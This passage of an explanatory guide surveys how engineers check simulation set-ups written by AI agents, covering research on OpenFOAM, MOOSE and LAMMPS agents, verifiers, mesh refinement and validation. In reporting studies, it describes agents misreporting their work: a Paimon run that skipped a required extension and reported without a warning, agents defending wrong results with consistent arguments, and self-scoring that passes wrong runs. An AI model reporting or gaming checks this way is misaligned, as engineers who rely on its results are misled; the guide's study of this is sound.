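Lie and colleagues then had the agent describe the finished model in three ways: a detailed prompt meant to reproduce it exactly, a technical report with equations, and a journal-style paragraph. They gave each description to a new agent that could not see the original code or results. All three agents produced simulations that ran and looked physically plausible, but none fully matched the original.

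The agent with the detailed prompt reproduced the geometry, wells and schedule. It used the same random seed, the number that fixes a computer's sequence of random values, but its rock properties still differed from the original. The original code drew all the permeabilities in a layer and then all the porosities, while the new code drew one of each for every cell in turn, so the same random numbers went to different cells and properties. This mattered little here, because each cell's properties were independent of its neighbours' and the differences averaged out. In rock with long connected channels, such a difference could change which wells the water reaches.

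The technical report led to a larger difference. It omitted how the fluids' densities change with pressure, and the agent that received it made both fluids incompressible, although they were compressible in the original model. In the original, pressure in the reservoir reduced the density difference between water and oil, and the two stayed fairly mixed as they moved. In the rebuilt version, the full density difference remained, so the water sank beneath the oil and ran along the permeable bottom layer. An engineer choosing where to put a well could draw opposite conclusions from the two models.

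The journal-style paragraph also led to an incompressible model with the producing wells in different places and a differently shaped dome. The new shape changed the pore volume, so "one pore volume" meant a different amount of water.

Lie and colleagues attribute these differences to choices that the texts left open, which is mostly right. But in the journal-style paragraph, the fluids have "constant densities", which most readers would take to mean incompressible. The agent that worked from this paragraph followed it correctly, but the paragraph misdescribed the original model. So an agent's summary of its own work can misstate an assumption as well as omit one.

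### Why defaults never reach the log

The user had asked for every assumption, and the agent kept a log of them. The log omitted compressibility because the agent never made a decision about it. The agent's code relied on the simulator's standard treatment of density, which assumed compressibility. Lie and colleagues write that the log records what the agent decided but not "what the agent inherited". Descriptions written from the log have the same gap.

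Reading the code would not have helped much either. The agent that chose incompressible fluids wrote two lines to specify this, which a reviewer can find and delete. The original model had no line specifying that its fluids were compressible, just as the steel bar was insulated because a condition was missing from the code.

Lie and colleagues expect better agents to make fewer explicit mistakes but not automatically fewer tacit ones. "Automatically" is the important word, because an agent can look up defaults perfectly well if someone tells it to. They propose that the agent keep a checklist of everything a configuration leaves to the simulator, and then log each item or ask the user to confirm it. They also want simulators to report their defaults in a form that an agent can inspect. Until simulators do that, a user can have the assistant carry out an audit:

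1. List every setting in force once the model is built, including those that nobody set. If the software cannot print such a list, the assistant can go through each command in the input and look up the options it omits, in the documentation for the installed version.
2. Compare the list with the specification. The domain expert decides which of the unmentioned settings could affect the quantity of interest.
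3. Test the doubtful ones by changing them, one at a time, in a small and quick version of the model. If the answer moves by a significant part of the acceptable error, the setting belongs in the specification.
4. Write the accepted values into the input file even where they equal the defaults, and record the software version, because a later version may have different ones.

For the reservoir, the third step would have required one extra run with compressibility set to zero. But the audit finds only effects that have a setting in the model being used. If a heat-conduction model of the bar has no setting for the surrounding air, the air can appear only in the specification's entry for excluded physics.

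### Rebuilding the model to test the text

Anyone with an assistant can also use the reconstruction experiment as a test. The user gives a fresh agent only the specification, has it build the model, and compares the new version with the existing one. The comparison needs to cover the settings as well as the results, since two differences may cancel each other out in the number of interest. Each difference points to a gap in the specification or a mistake by one of the agents. The user decides which version was intended and adds a line to the specification.

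For decades, people have tested each other by having several groups simulate the same written problem. *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent case in which research groups and companies simulated the underground storage of carbon dioxide. The organisers took unusual care to make the problem statement precise. They tried out drafts on four likely participants, published the final version, shared sample input files and held workshops to clear up ambiguities. Of the 45 groups that signed up, 18 submitted valid results. Several of the reported quantities commonly differed between submissions by a factor of two to three.

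The participants also filled in questionnaires about their simulators, grids and solvers, but these documented choices did not explain most of the variation. Nordbotten and colleagues conclude that unreported human choices mattered at least as much as the documented ones. The exact share is uncertain because they reached this conclusion partly by elimination and most of the grids were too coarse for a settled answer. Mistakes are easier to see, since participants updated or corrected 80 percent of the submitted data after the deadline. Still, two groups with different simulators got very similar results on the laboratory-scale version of the problem, so a written description can be enough for separate groups to agree.

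With an assistant, a rebuild may take an hour instead of the eighteen months that this project allowed. But agreement between the two versions proves less than disagreement would. The agent with the detailed prompt also arrived at compressible fluids, so comparing only that version with the original would not have revealed the missing assumption. Agents built on the same language model tend to make the same guesses, and models in the same simulator inherit the same defaults, so it helps to rebuild with a different language model and a different simulator. Neither change helps if the specification is wrong, because both versions will then contain the same mistake, and any later check against the specification will miss it.

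## Checking that the generated set-up describes the intended physics

Even with a correct specification, an assistant can write an input file that describes a different problem. It has to translate the specification into the simulator's input language, and many mistranslations run without producing an error. Many published success rates do not measure how often this happens.

### What published success rates count

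Qu and colleagues report that ChatCFD, an OpenFOAM agent, completed 82.1 percent of its test cases but scored only 68.1 percent on physical fidelity, which combines checks of the conditions, the physical models and the features of the flow. Those cases came from OpenFOAM's tutorials and wiki or were slight variations on them. *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatCFD's accuracy at about 30 percent on cases from research papers, compared with about 80 percent on tutorial-like cases. ChatCFD relies on templates from matching tutorials, and a research case may combine a solver and a turbulence model that no tutorial combines.

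Fan and colleagues built a successor, PhyNiKCE, which uses fixed rules to pick compatible settings. They ran it 100 times on air flowing past a wing section and gas flowing through a nozzle. Of these runs, 81 percent executed and 51 percent were accurate, but a run counted as executed once it had completed ten time steps.

Of the 49 failed runs, 32 diverged or turned unphysical, and in 7 the agent used up its allowance of repairs. The other 10 ran to the end without reporting an error but solved the wrong problem, for example by setting the wing at 0° to the air instead of the requested 10°. This wing section is symmetrical, so it produces no lift at 0°. These 10 runs were about one in six of those that finished.

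In *AutoFOAM*, Neelan and Seshaditya (2026) report that their agent ran all 110 test cases without a fatal error. The agent also scores its own runs, mostly on convergence. It awards the points for boundary conditions if an inlet and an outlet exist, regardless of their values. Neelan and Seshaditya acknowledge that a run with an entirely wrong drag coefficient can pass. Such a run can also harm the next version of the model, because runs that score above 0.65 become its training data.

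*SwarmFoam* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass rate of 84 percent on 25 cases, counting a case as passed if its run completed. In one request that the paper discusses in detail, the user asks for a turbulence calculation but names icoFoam, an OpenFOAM solver for smooth, laminar flow that has no turbulence model. The run finished, and the researchers concluded that the agent had understood the request accurately, but a finished run cannot show whether the user wanted a turbulence calculation or that particular solver.

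According to *CFD Forge* (2026), most AI agents for fluid-flow simulation either count a run as successful if it finishes without errors or leave that judgement to a language model or a person.

### Errors with and without a message

In *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose coding agent nine variations on OpenFOAM tutorials. With its standard instructions and the model MiniMax-M2.1, the agent finished four. The researchers then told it to start from the closest tutorial, change as little as possible and use the error logs to fix problems. With these instructions, it finished all nine, and seven closely matched the reference flow.

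The logs work well for the errors they cover. In one run, OpenFOAM stopped because a file specified a type of gas mixture that the installed version doesn't support. The error message included both the unsupported value and a supported one, and replacing the first with the second fixed the problem.

Four other tasks asked for flow around an obstacle, such as a cylinder or a diamond. In two of them, the agent's mesh contained no obstacle. In a third, the agent reused the mesh from a tutorial with an off-centre cylinder and never moved it to the requested position. An empty channel is a valid case in OpenFOAM, so the agent received no error message that would have prompted a repair.

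Xiao and colleagues say that errors of this kind require a deeper understanding of the physics than the agent has. Some do, but anyone can see from a picture of the mesh that the cylinder is missing. The agent's instructions may be partly to blame, because their "validate" step consisted of confirming that the run had reached its end time and listing the output folders, with no mention of the geometry. GPT-5.2 produced usable meshes for all four tasks, so a missing obstacle in a simple two-dimensional channel may already be rare. A wrong coefficient is harder to spot because it doesn't show in a picture of the mesh.

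### Reading the equations off the input

Song and colleagues found a way to check coefficients and equations without running anything. It relies on the structure of MOOSE input files, in which the user builds an equation from ready-made objects called kernels, each of which adds one known term, and sets the boundary conditions with other objects. For the steel bar, one kernel adds the term for heat stored in the metal, and another adds the term for heat conducted along it. Two boundary objects fix the temperatures at the ends. Anyone who knows which term each object adds can write down the equation that the file encodes.

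Their verifier does this automatically, in three steps:

1. It looks up each kernel in a table of 130 kernel types and records the term, the variable it acts on and its coefficient, which it traces through the material definitions if necessary. It does the same for the boundary conditions, the initial conditions and the choice between a steady and a time-dependent calculation.
2. It pairs each item with the matching item in a reference description of the intended problem.
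3. It marks each comparison as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An item with no partner is normally a violation, and anything the verifier cannot interpret is unresolved.

For the accidentally insulated bar, the reference sets the right end to 20 °C but the file sets no condition there, so the verifier reports a missing boundary condition. The verifier does not use a language model, and it ignores differences that do not change the physics, such as splitting one conduction term into two halves.

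Song and colleagues tested the verifier on altered copies of correct files. Its result stayed the same after all 962 harmless rewrites, whereas a plain comparison of objects and values flagged 742 of them. Of 1,313 harmful changes, such as a reversed sign or a doubled coefficient, the verifier flagged 1,286, accepted none, and was inconclusive on the other 27.

### How many running inputs are wrong

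The researchers then built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests in plain technical language, each with an expert reference input. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the others cover flow through porous rock, elastic and permanent deformation, and moving boundaries between phases of a material. Three models wrote each input from the request alone. Newer models first wrote down the specification they intended to follow.

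| Model | Wrote a specification first | Inputs that ran, of 220 | Ran but violated the reference | Ran and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The last two columns do not add up to the number that ran because the verifier left some inputs unresolved. "Ran" includes inputs that started solving and failed later. Counting only those that ran to completion changes the results little, with 39 to 56 percent violating the reference for the first three models. Writing a specification first did not help GPT-5.4 much, since 57 percent of its running inputs were still wrong.

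Of the 180 violating inputs from the first three models, 104 had a wrong coefficient, 83 a wrong boundary condition, 30 a missing, extra or wrong term, and 24 a wrong initial condition. Some inputs had more than one of these faults. The high number of wrong coefficients is surprising because the prompt included instructions to copy every stated value exactly and never replace a value with 1.0. In another run, GPT-5.4 gave a temperature equation a coefficient of 1 where its own specification required 30.

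A violation might make no practical difference, so Song and colleagues also solved a subset of 98 cases and compared the results with the reference solutions. The error exceeded 1 percent in 56 of the 63 violating outputs that they could compare, and in 6 of the 48 outputs that passed every check. The typical error was almost twice the size of the solution for the violating outputs and about 0.004 percent for the others. Two of the 6 inaccurate outputs that passed had the right equations but a mesh far too coarse for them, which can't be detected by reading the equations.

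These rates probably overstate how often a current assistant gets the physics wrong. Each model had one attempt and could not consult documentation or run the file, and the OpenAI models had reasoning switched off. The difference between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra also shows how quickly such rates can go out of date. The verifier also compares files literally, so it flags a file that uses another system of units or a mirror image of the geometry. One output it flagged had turned an elastic bar problem into an equivalent diffusion problem and got the right answer.

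The gap between inputs that run and inputs that are correct will probably persist after these percentages are out of date. Nearly all assistants now run their own input files and fix the crashes, but this mainly increases the number of inputs that run. When Song and colleagues gave the models the run log for one round of repair, the OpenAI models' agreement with the references barely changed.

### How a correct checker can make the code worse

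The next step is to give the verifier's report to the model and let it correct its own file. Song and colleagues tried this with seven models. Each model wrote a specification from the request, then an input file, and then made one repair. In one version of the experiment, the model reviewed its file against the request and its own specification. In another, it received the verifier's list of differences between the file and that specification.

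The researchers compared each file with the expert reference and scored it from 0 to 1 by the weighted share of checks it passed. Compared with the simple review, the verifier's report raised GPT-6 Sol's score by 0.024 but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.037 and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.048. The changes are small, but a correct list of differences should not lower the score at all.

Suppose a model misreads the request for the steel bar and writes in its specification that the right end is insulated, but still sets that end to 20 °C in the input file, as the request says. The verifier compares the two and correctly reports that the file has 20 °C where the specification has insulation. The model then deletes the correct boundary condition to remove the mismatch. In 28 of the 35 cases where the report made one of GPT-5.4 mini's files worse, the model had likewise removed a reported mismatch with its own specification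 and so created new violations of the expert reference. The simple review never caused this in GPT-5.4 mini's files, presumably because a model that misread the request once does not apply its misreading as strictly as software does.

To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the specifications of three models in steps, fixing a third of the errors, then two thirds, then all that they could. The verifier's report became more useful at every step, and with the corrected specifications it beat the simple review for all three models. Running the files would not have exposed the problem, because slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after the harmful repairs than after the simple review.

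An expert's time is better spent confirming the specification than supervising individual repairs. When a checker reports a mismatch, someone should decide whether the specification or the file is wrong before the assistant edits anything. If the assistant wrote both, the mismatch shows only that the assistant contradicted itself.

The same kind of verifier could work for FEniCS and several other packages whose input states the equations term by term. It would not transfer directly to OpenFOAM, where the user picks a solver with the equations already built in.

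### Silent errors in molecular simulations

The input file for a molecular simulation also contains no equation to read term by term. A script for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, is a sequence of commands, and a single option can change what a command measures. Park and colleagues traced several of Paimon's silent errors to such options.

In one task, the agent had to measure how far lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte, excluding any overall drift of the system. LAMMPS's command for measuring this movement has an option called "com", for centre of mass, which the agent switched on. But that option subtracts the average movement of the selected atoms, here the lithium ions, instead of the drift of the whole liquid. The script ran and gave plausible-looking distances. This mistake accounted for every failure of the basic agent, which wrote a correct script only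 1 percent of the time.

The silent errors the researchers found in a second task, on heat conduction, occurred because the agent left out "virial", an option the heat-flow calculation needs. In the full battery workflow, another agent misread the format of a log file and started the main simulation from the wrong point in the previous one.

Park and colleagues added two components to catch such errors. The annotator is a language model that marks the passages of the LAMMPS manual relevant to the task. The critic is a group of language model calls that review the script before it runs, or the results before the agent hands them on, and vote to pass the work, fail it or send it back with comments. The agent used GPT-5 mini, while the annotator and critic used the stronger GPT-5.

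Adding the annotator raised the pass rate on the lithium task from 1 to 66 percent. On heat conduction, the annotator raised it from 42 to 72 percent, and adding the critic raised it to 95 percent because the critic compared the script with the manual and found the missing option. The third task, depositing copper atoms on a surface, was harder. The pass rate rose from 0 to 19 percent with the annotator and to 34 percent with the critic as well, and it reached 64 percent when GPT-5.4 replaced all the models.

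The annotator may have helped so much because manuals assume a human reader who already knows the field. It fell short in the copper task because it saw only one page at a time, and one restriction on the region for new atoms appears under the deposition command, not under the command that defines regions. This mistake was at least easy to notice, because the simulation crashed.

Park and colleagues had Paimon carry out the whole battery calculation 30 times, with the critic but without its memory of earlier runs. Experts graded each result by its effect on the user and found 22 clean runs, 4 with benign errors and 4 with silent errors. A single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and written procedures passed 17 times, with 1 loud error and 12 silent ones. If the two arrangements were equally prone to silent errors, a gap that large would occur by chance in about 1 in 25 experiments. The researchers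 warn that they did not tune the single agent to perform as well as it could, so the comparison does not show that several agents are generally better than one.

One of Paimon's silent errors was mostly a reporting problem. The written procedure required the agent to extend the simulation if a straight line fitted the data too poorly. In four runs the fit fell slightly short, but the agent reported the result without extending the simulation. In three of those reports, the agent said the fit was inadequate and recommended a longer run, so the experts called the error benign. The fourth report didn't include the warning, so its user would have had no reason to doubt the result.

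The researchers' method of grading scripts is also useful outside their experiment. They wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each task, such as whether the time step is 1 fs, and a language model answered them for every script. Its verdicts matched human experts' on all 50 scripts that both examined. A language model evidently checks scripts much better when an expert has already decided what to check.

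### How to read a generated input

A person can do by hand roughly what the MOOSE verifier does, for example with one of the most complex MooseBench requests. It describes a tube 10 cm long in which substance A turns into B, and B turns into C. A enters from the left at 5 mol/m³. A degrades at a rate of 1 per second and B at 0.5 per second. C leaves at the right, where its concentration is zero. All other boundaries are closed, and the simulation covers one second.

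**1. Write the equations from the specification before opening the file.** Reading the file first makes it easy to accept whatever is there. Here D stands for how fast each substance spreads:

∂A/∂t = D_A ∂²A/∂x² − 1·A

∂B/∂t = D_B ∂²B/∂x² + 1·A − 0.5·B

∂C/∂t = D_C ∂²C/∂x² + 0.5·B

That makes ten terms. With three substances and two ends of the tube, there are also six boundary conditions.

**2. List the terms in the file and match them.** Each written term needs one partner in the file, and each term in the file needs one on paper. For substance B, the match in MOOSE looks like this:

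| Written term | Kernel in the file | Coefficient to find |
|---|---|---|
| ∂B/∂t | TimeDerivative | None |
| D_B ∂²B/∂x² | CoefDiffusion | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| + 1·A | CoupledForce, with A as the source | 1 |
| − 0.5·B | CoefReaction | 0.5 |

Other kernels can add the same terms, so the names may differ. A term with no match on the other side counts as an error until someone explains it.

**3. Check the signs.** MOOSE moves every term to one side of the equation, which reverses some signs. The last two rows of the table both have positive coefficients, although one term creates B and the other removes it. An assistant that copies the minus sign from the written equation turns a loss into a gain. If it does this to substance A, the concentration 1 cm into the tube after one second is about 3.8 mol/m³ instead of 1.6, and the curve still looks ordinary. Kernels with similar names can also have different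 sign conventions. MatReaction has a minus sign built in, so a positive value there creates the substance. Experts get this wrong too. Song and colleagues had to correct the signs of 38 reaction terms in their own reference files.

**4. Each coefficient needs tracing to the term that uses it.** The right number can be in the file and still have no effect, as in one MooseBench output that set a diffusivity through a parameter MOOSE ignores. A coefficient of exactly 1 is suspicious unless the specification asks for it, as it does here for the first reaction. The rates also have to agree with each other, because B must gain whatever A loses.

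**5. Unit conversion.** The request gives the tube's length as 10 centimetres and the diffusivities in square metres per second, so the length in the file should be 0.1 metres. Entering 10 would make the tube a hundred times too long.

**6. Check every variable at every boundary.** MOOSE lets nothing through a boundary that has no condition, so four of the six conditions can be left out of the file. The other two, for A at the left and C at the right, have to be there. The one for C is easy to miss because almost nothing travels more than a few centimetres in one second, so the output would look the same without it. The mistake would appear only when somebody reused the file for a run of several minutes. For a more complicated shape, this step should include a picture of the mesh with each boundary labelled.

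**7. Time dependence and starting concentrations**

The file should describe a time-dependent calculation that ends at one second. A steady calculation would give only the final state, after C has had several minutes to spread along the tube. The request does not mention starting concentrations, so MOOSE will default to zero. The user probably meant zero but should confirm it.

A reader with little time should begin with the coefficients and boundary conditions, where most of the MooseBench violations were.

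For OpenFOAM, the second and third steps become looking up which equations the chosen solver solves and checking that they include everything in the specification, such as turbulence or heat. For LAMMPS, the reader looks up every option of the commands that produce the quantity of interest, including options left unset. In both cases, the reader can answer a list of yes-or-no questions written from the specification instead of matching terms.

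The assistant can do much of the clerical work, such as listing the terms and the line where each coefficient appears. Asking it whether the set-up is right is less useful. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes agents that defended wrong results with sophisticated and consistent arguments, so further questions only produced more justification. It is better to give a fresh agent the input file without the original request and have it write out the equations and conditions it finds, which the expert can then compare with the specification. The fresh agent has no earlier answer to defend, though it may misread the file.

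Reading a file this closely takes time, and is most worthwhile when many runs share one set-up. *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD* (2026) describes a project to compare injector designs. Engineers inspected the mesh, boundary conditions and physical assumptions of one case while coding agents handled the files and commands. They then reused the reviewed case for 140 variants of the design. For each variant here, a reviewer needs to check only what changed, mainly the geometry and whether every boundary condition still applies to the right surface.

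## Checking numerical accuracy and agreement with experiment

An input file can describe the right problem and still give wrong numbers, because the mesh is too coarse, the time step is too long or the equations leave out something important. Four kinds of check can reveal these errors. From least to most effort, they are conservation balances, limiting cases with known answers, mesh and time-step refinement, and comparison with measurements. An assistant can do most of the computing for all four, but a person has to choose the cases and decide how much error is acceptable.

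### Conservation balances

Mass and energy are conserved, so a simulation should account for all of the mass and energy involved. Once temperatures in the steel bar stop changing, heat must leave the right end as fast as it enters the left, at about 20,000 watts per square metre for carbon steel. While the bar warms up, the balance must also include the heat stored in the metal.

*CFD Forge* describes an OpenFOAM agent that uses a similar check on mass in time-dependent flows. The check includes stored mass because it would otherwise reject correct runs.

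An assistant can calculate such balances after every run. A person should set the largest acceptable imbalance beforehand, and ordinary code should apply it, because comparing an imbalance with a limit doesn't require a language model. CFD Forge replayed 36 recorded simulation states, some with deliberately altered diagnostics. A language model judging the evidence by itself accepted 12 of the 13 detectable faults, while fixed numerical checks accepted none. The two arrangements also used different prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

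A simulation can pass a balance check even when it models the wrong problem. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent that sets up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. A user asked it to simulate injecting 2 kg per second for four years and then stopping. The agent's input files specified 5 or 10 kg per second with no end to the injection. The simulation still passed the mass balance check because the stored mass matched the injected mass. The accidentally insulated steel bar would also pass a heat balance check, since no heat enters or leaves once it has settled.

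The researchers also planted seven defects in another model and switched off the checks on its input. Five either crashed the run or failed the physical checks on its output. The two that passed were a negative density for the solid rock and a sealing layer as permeable as the storage zone beneath it. Both are easy to find by reading the input.

### Limiting cases with known answers

Many models have a simplified version with an exact solution. Taverniers and colleagues tested their simulator against the exact solution for Terzaghi consolidation, a classic problem in which a load slowly squeezes water out of soil. With their finest mesh and shortest time step, the largest errors were 0.3 percent in pressure and 1.1 percent in displacement. No agent took part, so the test covered only the simulator.

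Limiting cases are especially useful when an assistant has written new physics code. In *AI CFD Scientist*, Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026) had an agent write code for a fluid whose viscosity depends on how fast neighbouring layers slide past each other. The viscosity formula raises this sliding rate to the power n − 1, so at n = 1 the dependence disappears, and the fluid in the middle of a flat channel should move at 1.5 times the average speed. The agent's code came within 0.5 percent of that value.

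The result at n = 1 shows that the new code works correctly when the new effect is switched off, but it barely tests the effect itself. If the agent had mistakenly written 1 − n instead of n − 1, the result would have been the same. A second case at n = 0.5, with the constant part of the viscosity set to zero, would expose the error, because the exact ratio is 1.33 and the faulty code would give 1.6.

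Some exact solutions are also too simple to show whether a mesh is fine enough. *PDE-Agents* (2026) reports tests of an assistant's solver on three problems, each with five meshes. In two of the problems, the error fell with the square of the cell size, as theory predicts. In the third, it was about a billionth on every mesh, because the exact solution was a straight line, which even a coarse mesh can represent exactly. The steel bar also has a straight-line solution, so it is a good test of boundary conditions but not of mesh size. An assistant can find and run dozens of textbook cases, but the domain expert has to choose ones that include the effects that matter in the real problem.

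### Refining the mesh

Most real problems have no exact solution to compare with. Instead, the assistant can repeat the simulation on finer meshes and see how the answer changes. Suppose it simulates water flowing through a valve, and the quantity of interest is the pressure drop. Each mesh has cells half as wide as the one before:

| Mesh | Cell width | Pressure drop (kPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 4h | 6.80 |
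| Medium | 2h | 9.20 |
| Fine | h | 9.80 |

If the meshes are fine enough, the result f depends on the cell width in a simple way:

f(h) = f₀ + C hᵖ

Here f₀ is the result for infinitely small cells, C is a constant, and p is the order of convergence, which determines how fast the error shrinks. Subtracting the equations for neighbouring meshes removes f₀, and dividing one difference by the other removes C:

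2ᵖ = (9.20 − 6.80) / (9.80 − 9.20) = 4, so p = 2

Halving the cells therefore cuts the error to a quarter. The same equations give the value for infinitely small cells, a step called Richardson extrapolation:

f₀ = 9.80 + (9.80 − 9.20) / (2² − 1) = 10.00

The grid convergence index, which the engineer Patrick Roache proposed, turns this into an error band with a safety factor. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, recommends a factor of 1.25 for three or more meshes and 3 for only two:

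GCI = 1.25 × (9.80 − 9.20) / 9.80 / (2² − 1) ≈ 0.026

The fine-mesh result therefore has a numerical uncertainty of about 2.6 percent, or 0.25 kPa.

Suppose the assistant had set the water's inlet speed 10 percent too high. The pressure drop across a valve grows roughly with the square of the speed, so the three results would each be about 21 percent too high, at about 8.23, 11.13 and 11.86. The observed order would still be 2 and the index still 2.6 percent. As with the insulated bar, refining the mesh cannot reveal a wrong boundary condition.

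### What can go wrong in a refinement study

An assistant can make the meshes, run the simulations on them and do this arithmetic alone. But it can also report a reassuring figure from a poor study, so a person should check four things.

Two nearly identical meshes give nearly identical results, even when both are inaccurate. The NPARC tutorial therefore recommends refining the cells by a factor of at least 1.1 each time. The automatic mesh check in AI CFD Scientist refines by only about 10 percent near walls and 5 percent elsewhere, and calls for a fuller study if a result changes by more than 5 percent. On the valve's medium mesh, such a refinement would change the pressure drop by less than 2 percent, so the mesh would pass even though its result is 8 percent below the extrapolated value.

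An observed order of convergence far above the method's theoretical order usually means that the coarsest mesh is too coarse for the grid convergence index formula to hold. *XRePIT* (2025) includes a mesh refinement study of heat transfer in OpenFOAM, whose standard methods are second order. The three meshes gave results of 45.98, 55.37 and 57.50, with an observed order of 5.34. Based on the cell counts of the two finer meshes, that order gives a grid convergence index of about 1.2 percent, while an order of 2 would give about 5.6 percent. The cautious choice is to use the theoretical order when the observed order is higher.

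The tutorial also suggests checking that the meshes are fine enough by comparing the index for the two finer meshes with the index for the two coarser ones. With three meshes and an order calculated from the same three results, this comparison always reduces to the fine result divided by the medium one. That ratio is near 1 whenever the two results are close, so the check adds almost nothing. A fourth mesh provides a real test because its result can be compared with a prediction. For the valve, the formula predicts 9.95 kPa, and a result of 10.3 kPa would show that the error band was too narrow.

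In one CFD Forge session, the user asked whether a supersonic flow result depended on the mesh. The language model refined the mesh and, after both runs passed their checks, proposed accepting the result. The fixed rules returned "inconclusive" instead, because nobody had specified how much change was acceptable. Including an acceptable error in the specification supplies that limit.

The same procedure works for time steps, and physical checks can't replace it. Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step of a simulation a thousand times longer and switched off a feature that steadies the solver. The run passed every physical check, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6 percent. The simulated period also has to be long enough. In CFD Forge's simulation of turbulent flow past a cube, the average drag had settled but the sideways forces were still growing.

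### Comparing the result with a measurement

The next step is validation, which compares the simulated pressure drop with one measured in a real valve. V&V 20, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), sets out how to make the comparison. Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, explains the method in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*.

Suppose a laboratory measures a pressure drop of 9.10 kPa in the same valve at the same flow rate. The difference between simulation and measurement is

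E = 9.80 − 9.10 = 0.70

This difference combines four errors:

E = model error + input error + numerical error − measurement error

The model error comes from the modelling assumptions, and it is the one the comparison is meant to find. Nobody knows the other three exactly, but an engineer can estimate how large they might be. Say the 95 percent uncertainties are 0.25 for the numerical error (the grid convergence index), 0.30 for the inputs and 0.20 for the measurement. Independent errors partly cancel, so their uncertainties combine as squares:

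U = √(0.25² + 0.30² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.44

The model error then lies within E ± U, between 0.26 and 1.14 kPa, with about 95 percent confidence. Zero is outside this range, so the model very probably predicts too large a pressure drop. The cause may be a poor turbulence model, a wrong assumption about the valve's surface, or an undetected mistake in the set-up, but the calculation does not show which.

A finer mesh would make the disagreement worse, because the simulated value is converging to 10.00. The medium mesh gave 9.20, almost exactly the measured value, but only because its numerical error of about −0.80 happened to cancel most of the model error. An assistant that refined the mesh only until the simulation matched the experiment would have stopped there and reported excellent agreement. This is a good reason to finish the refinement study before looking at the measurement.

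If the laboratory had measured 9.60, the difference would be 0.20 and the model error would lie between −0.24 and 0.64. Any model error would then be too small to distinguish from the other uncertainties, but this would not show that the model is right. A less precise experiment makes this outcome more likely. With a measurement uncertainty of 1.0 instead of 0.20, U would be 1.07, and even the original difference of 0.70 would be too small to show a model error.

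An assistant can calculate the input uncertainty by changing each input slightly and rerunning the simulation. If the flow rate is uncertain by 1.5 percent, for example, the pressure drop is uncertain by about 3 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.30. But someone who knows the apparatus has to supply the 1.5 percent figure.

A person also has to judge whether the experiment is relevant to the simulation's intended use. The V&V 20 calculation applies only to the conditions of the experiment. According to ASME's *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), confidence in predictions for other conditions depends on having enough comparisons and on how the intended use relates to the conditions they covered. For example, measurements on a fully open valve are little help in judging a simulation of the same valve when it is nearly closed.

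### AutoMOOSE's Skeptic

Some assistants now run their own physical checks on every finished simulation. *AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes one that uses MOOSE to simulate changes in the internal structure of metals. Its last agent, the Skeptic, tests each run against physical laws and labels it credible or falsified.

Most of the tests concern grain growth. Copper consists of many small crystals, or grains, and in hot metal the larger ones grow at the expense of the smaller ones. In a thin layer, the number of grains N should fall according to

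1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = kt

where N₀ is the starting number and k is a rate that rises with temperature. The Skeptic checks that:

- the run reached its planned end time
- the number of grains never rose
- the starting number matched the request
- 1/N plotted against time is close to a straight line (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit) with a positive slope
- over several temperatures, k rises in the way theory predicts

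For an iron-chromium alloy that separates into two phases, the Skeptic applies three stricter tests. The total amount of chromium must stay constant to within one part in 100,000, the free energy must fall, and the two phases must approach their known compositions. The paper's one alloy simulation passed all three.

On 25 grain-growth tasks, AutoMOOSE always wrote a valid input file. Nineteen runs ended with fewer grains than they started with, and the Skeptic rated 15 of them credible. The other four had an R² below 0.90, but that may not mean anything was wrong with them. Two of the human-written simulations used for comparison had R² values of 0.75 and 0.80. Those two started with just 15 grains, so each grain that vanished made a visible step in the line.

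Manna and colleagues say that the Skeptic independently confirmed the 15 runs that met the benchmark's criteria. But those criteria also require a completed run, a straight line and a positive rate, so the agreement was almost guaranteed.

The Skeptic's main weakness is that it can miss a wrong material, because the wrong material obeys the same laws as the right one. In four tasks, AutoMOOSE used placeholder constants instead of copper's, which made the grain boundaries far too mobile. Three of these runs still showed a falling number of grains, a good straight-line fit and a positive rate. They failed only because they did not finish. On a faster computer they might have produced credible results, even though the constants did not describe a real metal.

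The temperature test can miss large errors too. Manna and colleagues set the activation energy, which determines how strongly the rate depends on temperature, to 0.230 electronvolts and then tried to recover it from the simulated rates. Runs with 15 grains gave 0.296, which is 29 percent too high, even though the points lay almost perfectly on a line (R² = 0.994). Another 1,000 simulations with different numbers of grains gave 0.228 after correcting for the small size of the samples. This is good evidence that the software handles temperature correctly, but it doesn't show that 0.230 is the right value for copper, because the researchers had entered that number themselves.

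For five of the 15 credible tasks, the published requests specify between 40 and 200 grains, but the results table shows 30 at the start of each run. The task categories in the two lists don't match either, so the researchers may have published different requests from the ones they used. If they did use the published requests, the Skeptic missed a mismatch that one of its tests is meant to catch.

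### The Sleipner A platform

Human engineers can also trust a wrong number that has passed many checks. On 23 August 1991, builders were lowering the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, into a Norwegian fjord so that they could attach the deck. A wall gave way when the base was about five metres short of the planned depth. The base flooded, sank and imploded, and the total loss was about $700 million.

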